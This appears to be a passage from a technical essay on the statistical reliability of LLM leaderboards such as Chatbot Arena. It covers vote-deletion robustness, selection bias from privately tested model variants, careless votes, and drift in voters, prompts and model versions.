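Clustering widens an interval when some of the votes share an error, such as one person's taste. If all the votes share the same error, no way of resampling them will show it. Suppose a fault on the site cut off A's answer in 5% of the votes between A and B, and A lost all of them. A's win rate against B would fall from 60% to 57%, and its lead from 70 points to 49. About 5% of the votes in every bootstrap replicate would be faulty, so the replicates would centre on a lead of 49 points.

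With 1,000 votes between A and B, the interval for this pair alone would run from 27 to 71 and just contain the true gap. With 100,000 votes, it would run from 47 to 51. More votes reduce the random error but not the shared error, so the interval narrows around the wrong value.

### Deleting the most influential votes

A ranking can also depend on very few votes. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, searched for small sets of votes whose deletion changes the top of a leaderboard. Testing every possible set would take too long. At one second per set, testing every set of four observations out of 400 would take over 33 years, according to *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* (2020). Huang and colleagues therefore used an approximation from that paper to choose the votes, then checked the result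 exactly.

The approximation uses the same quantities as the sandwich formula. For two models $i$ and $j$, the influence of vote $t$ on the gap between them is

$$\psi_t = c^\top H^{-1} g_t,$$

where $c$ is $+1$ for model $i$, $-1$ for model $j$ and 0 for the rest. Deleting vote $t$ lowers the gap by about $\psi_t$. To test first place, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Fit the scores to all the votes.
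2. Take the leader and the model closest to it.
3. Compute $\psi_t$ for every vote and delete the votes that help the leader most, up to a chosen limit.
4. Refit the scores to the remaining votes and see whether the order has changed.
5. If it has not, repeat steps 3 and 4 with the next-closest model.

Because of the refit, every change the procedure reports is real. The procedure can still miss smaller sets of votes, particularly when votes have a large effect only in combination.

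In the worked example, A's wins over B have the most influence on the gap between them, about 0.2 points each. By that estimate, it would take deleting 358 of these wins to erase A's 70-point lead. An exact refit shows that deleting 293, nearly 10% of the 3,000 votes, is enough, because each deletion increases the influence of the remaining votes.

Real leaderboards needed far fewer. The last column uses the approximate ranks of 2024, under which a model shares first place unless another model's interval lies entirely above its own:

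| Data | Votes or games | Deletions that swap first and second | Deletions that change first place by intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 57,477 | 2 | 29 |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 | not tested |
| Vision Arena | 29,845 | 28 | 125 |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 160 |
| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 | 25 |
| MT-bench, AI judge | 2,400 | 40 | 40 |
| MT-bench, expert annotators | 3,355 | 92 | 92 |

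Two preview versions of GPT-4 held the top places in the Chatbot Arena data. Both deleted votes were losses of the lower-placed version to much weaker models. A control test by Huang and colleagues shows that the two versions were practically level. They deleted 1% of the votes at random, 100 times, and the leader kept its place in 77 trials. Random deletion of 1% shifts a gap by about a tenth of its standard error, so the lead must have been only about 0.07 standard errors. With that lead, the order would reverse in 47% of bootstrap replicates, and the two confidence intervals would overlap almost completely. On the other leaderboards the leader kept its place in all 100 trials, but a lead of 0.3 standard errors would usually be enough for that.

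The number of deletions needed is closely related to the standard error. The sandwich formula adds up the squares of all the influences, whereas deletion adds up the largest influences without squaring them. If two models have met $N$ times and are close in strength, reversing a lead of $z$ standard errors takes about $z\sqrt N$ deletions. For example, a model that wins 5,100 of 10,000 votes leads by two standard errors, and deleting 201 of its wins, or about 2% of the votes, puts it behind. With a million votes and the same win rate, its lead would be 20 standard errors, but deleting about 2% of the votes would still reverse it. The percentage therefore depends on the size of the lead, regardless of how certain the lead is.

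Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench is more robust because it has expert annotators and carefully written questions. The experts may matter little, since MT-bench also needed many deletions with an AI judge, and basketball, which involves no votes, needed very few. MT-bench also compares only six models, so each appears in a third of the votes on average, compared with 3% for the 64 models in the Chatbot Arena data. All the deleted Chatbot Arena votes involved at least one of the two models that changed places, so measuring deletions as a percentage of the whole dataset makes a large leaderboard look more fragile than a small one.

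Changes in the interval-based ranks are harder to dismiss. In most cases, the deletions only let another model join a shared first place, which takes few deletions if its interval was already close to overlapping. In WebDev Arena, however, one model held first place alone, with an interval clear of all the others, and lost that position after 160 deletions, so overlap in the original intervals can't explain the change. The minimum number of deletions needed should be lower than 160, since 18 already swap the first two scores, and a model with the lower score cannot have an interval entirely above its rival's.

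Even so, the square-root rule implies that deleting a few percent of the votes, chosen for that purpose, can undo a barely significant lead. The fragility of WebDev's first place is a problem only if about that many votes could all be wrong in the same direction, for example because of bots or a fault in the site. Collecting more votes or changing the resampling unit cannot settle whether that is so, but reading the influential votes might help. Huang and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 to judge the two influential votes from Chatbot Arena, and it preferred the losing answer both times. This is weak evidence of careless voting, because the procedure selects surprising results.

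### Publishing the best of several variants

Selection can bias a score even if every vote is sound. Suppose a developer privately tests ten equally good variants of a model and publishes the one with the highest score. All ten have a true score of 1200, and each measured score has a standard error of 10 points. The highest measured score will average about 1215 by luck alone. Resampling the winner's votes gives an interval that runs from about 1195 to 1235 on average, centred 15 points too high.

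| Equal variants tested | Average overstatement, in points | Coverage of the winner's 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 95% |
| 2 | 5.6 | 95% |
| 5 | 11.6 | 88% |
| 10 | 15.4 | 78% |
| 27 | 20.0 | 50% |

With two variants the coverage is still 95%, but nearly all the misses are now intervals that lie too high.

Someone with the votes for all ten variants could repeat the choice of a winner in every bootstrap replicate, which would reveal about 11 of the 15 points on average. This would miss the rest because resampling reproduces chance differences between variants as if they were real, as it does with ranks. Outsiders see only the published variant, so they cannot repeat the choice.

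Variants usually differ in quality, and then part of the winner's advantage is real. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for the average overstatement with $K$ candidates, which, leaving out a term for errors that all candidates share, is

$$(1-h^2)\,\sigma_w\,\kappa_K.$$

Here $\sigma_w$ is the standard deviation of the candidates' measured scores, $h^2$ is the share of their variance that comes from real differences, and $\kappa_K$ is the expected maximum of $K$ draws from a standard normal distribution. If the ten variants' true scores also had a standard deviation of 10 points, the winner would appear 22 points better than the average variant, and half of that gap would be real.

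This bias can also arise without private testing. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) points out that the model at the top of any leaderboard tends to have an inflated score, because luck helped put it there. It proposes publishing scores adjusted for selection, along with the probability of each rank.

### The dispute over private testing on Arena

On Arena, developers could choose among variants in this way. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* describes how the site tested an unreleased model anonymously, sent the result to its developer in private and then removed the model. Developers could test several variants. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, by researchers from Cohere and several universities and research institutes, identified 27 private variants from Meta on the main leaderboard in March 2025, shortly before the release of Llama 4. (Cohere competes on Arena.)

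The researchers also submitted two identical copies of one of Cohere's models. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. Arena replied that the intervals overlapped and that the difference was statistical noise. This is correct, since the 17-point difference is within the margin of about 30 points. But a developer who publishes only the higher score exploits this noise. With a standard error of about 11 points, choosing the higher-scoring of two identical models adds 6 points on average.

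A second pair, two different versions of a larger model, scored 1059 and 1097. That 38-point gap slightly exceeds its margin of about 34 points, so the versions probably did differ in quality.

The two sides disagree most about the size of the effect. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports a simulated gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. Arena objects that the researchers chose the spread of the simulated scores arbitrarily, and estimates the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each.

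Arena's figure is easy to check. If a third of the votes are ties and the opponents are about equally strong, 3,000 votes give a standard error of 5.2 points. With that error, the best-scoring of 50 equally good variants gains 12 points on average by chance. The simulated gains require the variants' measured scores to have a standard deviation of 27 to 65 points, far more than sampling error could produce with 3,000 votes. Most of such a gain would come from finding a variant that Arena's visitors actually prefer. Finding one this way may give developers who run many private tests an unfair advantage, but it isn't an error in the winner's score.

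Arena also argues that the bias disappears as new votes arrive. New votes are unbiased, but the old ones stay in the score unless the site discards them. If a model enters with 3,000 votes and a bias of 12 points, another 2,000 votes reduce the bias to about 7. If a developer tested more than ten variants in parallel, LMArena now keeps the released model's score "provisional" until it has received 2,000 new votes after release. A separate score calculated from only those 2,000 votes would remove the bias but have a wider interval. A model that stops receiving votes keeps its bias. *The Leaderboard Illusion* found that Arena had practically stopped showing 205 of 243 public models to visitors.

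### How many hidden variants a lead can withstand

Readers seldom know how many variants a developer tested. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, therefore calculate the largest number at which a published lead is still good evidence that the developer has a better model than a given competitor.

The required lead depends on how strongly the variants' scores are correlated. If all the variants answer the same benchmark questions, chance tends to push their scores up or down together, so testing more of them raises the maximum by less. A single one-sided test at the 5% level requires a lead of 1.64 standard errors. For 27 variants, a Bonferroni correction raises this to 2.90. In one of the paper's typical settings, 2.68 is enough if every pair of variants has a correlation of at least 0.56, and 2.31 is enough if every pair has a correlation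 of at least 0.86.

Yang and Chen applied the method to 394 leads between neighbouring models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks models by their accuracy on benchmarks. Only three leads exceeded even 1.64 standard errors, and the median lead was 0.17 standard errors. Sampling error alone made the other 391 inconclusive, regardless of what the models' developers did in private.

Selection has more effect per variant on Arena, because each variant collects its own votes and the random errors in their scores are nearly independent. In 135,632 public Arena votes on 52 models, Yang and Chen found correlations close to zero between scores of models from the same developer. With 27 variants, a lead must therefore exceed about 2.7 standard errors to be significant. The first model's lead was 2.47 standard errors, which is enough for a single test but too small if its developer had tested 27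 variants. Another lead near the top, of 3.9 standard errors, remained significant after every correction. The overlap rule behind the rank spread requires about 2.77 standard errors, so it happens to be about as strict as a correction for 27 hidden variants.

These calculations assume that the developer fixed the set of variants in advance. If the developer used Arena results to train the next variant, the thresholds no longer hold. A public record of every variant tested and a fresh set of votes on the released model would both help.

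### Careless votes

Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, tested how rankings change if some visitors vote at random. They used the Chatbot Arena data from the deletion study, treated the original votes as correct and gave random outcomes to 1%, 5% or 10% of them. With 10% of votes randomized, one of the three models they followed rose from 39th to 34th place, another fell from 36th to 41st, and the third stayed at 21st.

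These rank changes are weak evidence about careless voting in particular. The three models together took part in fewer than 10% of the votes, and Zhao and colleagues give no intervals for the ranks. Replacing just 1% of the votes moved one model by two places, so the models near it in the ranking were probably too close to separate anyway.

The systematic effect of random votes is that they pull every win rate towards 50%. If a share $r$ of the votes is random, a true win rate of $p$ becomes

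$$(1-r)\,p+\frac{r}{2}.$$

With $r=0.1$, A's win rate against B falls from 60% to 59%, and its lead falls from 70 points to 63. With 3,000 votes and a margin of 18 points, the interval would still normally contain 70, but with 300,000 votes the margin would be under 2 points and the interval would exclude 70. The order of the models should stay the same as long as random votes are equally common for all of them.

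Resampling by person would widen the intervals if only some people are careless, but it would not move them back towards 70. Careless votes are hard to find because honest people also disagree. Zhao and colleagues asked four computer science students to rate answers to open-ended questions on five criteria, with clear instructions and no time limit. The students' agreement never exceeded 0.28 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

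Comparing each person's overall ranking of the models with everyone else's might work better, but few Arena visitors vote often enough. A study could instead include some pairs in which one answer is clearly wrong. The error rate on those pairs would give an estimate of $r$, which could be used to correct for the shrinkage.

### Voters, prompts and models that change

A leaderboard often combines votes from several years, during which voters' standards may change. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 1,260,967 Arena votes cast from May 2023 to August 2024 between models whose versions stayed fixed. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from an average of 17.1%. It also rose by 1.90 points a month among voters the researchers could follow for at least a month, so changes in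 who voted cannot fully explain the rise.

Voters' preferences between the two models hardly changed. In 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes with a winner had a trend of 0.00 percentage points a month, with a standard error of 0.13. This is reassuring about the models' order, but the gaps between their scores can still shrink because Arena counts "both are bad" as a tie. Between January and August 2024, the share of votes with a winner fell by about 14 percentage points, while the stronger model kept winning two thirds of those votes. By a rough calculation, the average score gap between two unchanged models would have appeared to shrink from 83 points to 65 over that period.

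More votes from the same months would only measure this mixture of standards more precisely. Changing the resampling unit helps somewhat. When Chen and colleagues allowed for shocks that affect all votes in the same week, the standard error of their monthly trend rose from 0.07 to 0.18 points. However, a steady trend is present in every replicate, so it does not widen the interval.

Results from unchanged reference models can reveal this drift. For each model, Chen and colleagues estimated the monthly changes from pairs that did not include it, then subtracted them from its results. For 18 frequently tested models, this reduced the average trend in "both are bad" votes from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month.

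Prompts also change over time. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that the share of Arena prompts in English fell from over 80% to nearly 50% between April 2023 and January 2025. This matters most for retired models, which were tested only on older prompts. The researchers simulated four models and two kinds of task, with the second kind becoming more common halfway through. Retiring one model at that point changed the final ranking of all four. The simulation used extreme win rates, with one model beating another 90% of the time on one task and 20% on the other, so it shows that the problem can occur but not how large it is on Arena. Ranking models separately for each kind of prompt would reveal the problem, as would continuing to test some older models on new prompts.

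Finally, the model behind a name may change. Chen and colleagues classified 23 of 129 names as potentially referring to different versions over time, and 30% of the votes involved at least one of these names. A developer may also alter the hidden instructions or length limits of a supposedly fixed version. To detect such a change, an analyst can treat the model before and after a certain date as two separate models and compute an interval for the difference between their scores, provided the opponents are the same in both periods. Arena scored the dated versions of GPT-4 separately in this way.

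In April 2025, the Llama 4 model on Arena's leaderboard differed from the one Meta had released. Arena said the tested version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). No analysis of votes on the tested version could have shown how the released version would do, so Arena added the released version as a separate entry. By April 2026, Arena required developers to confirm in writing that the tested and released models were identical, and it would remove a model from the leaderboard if they turned out to differ.
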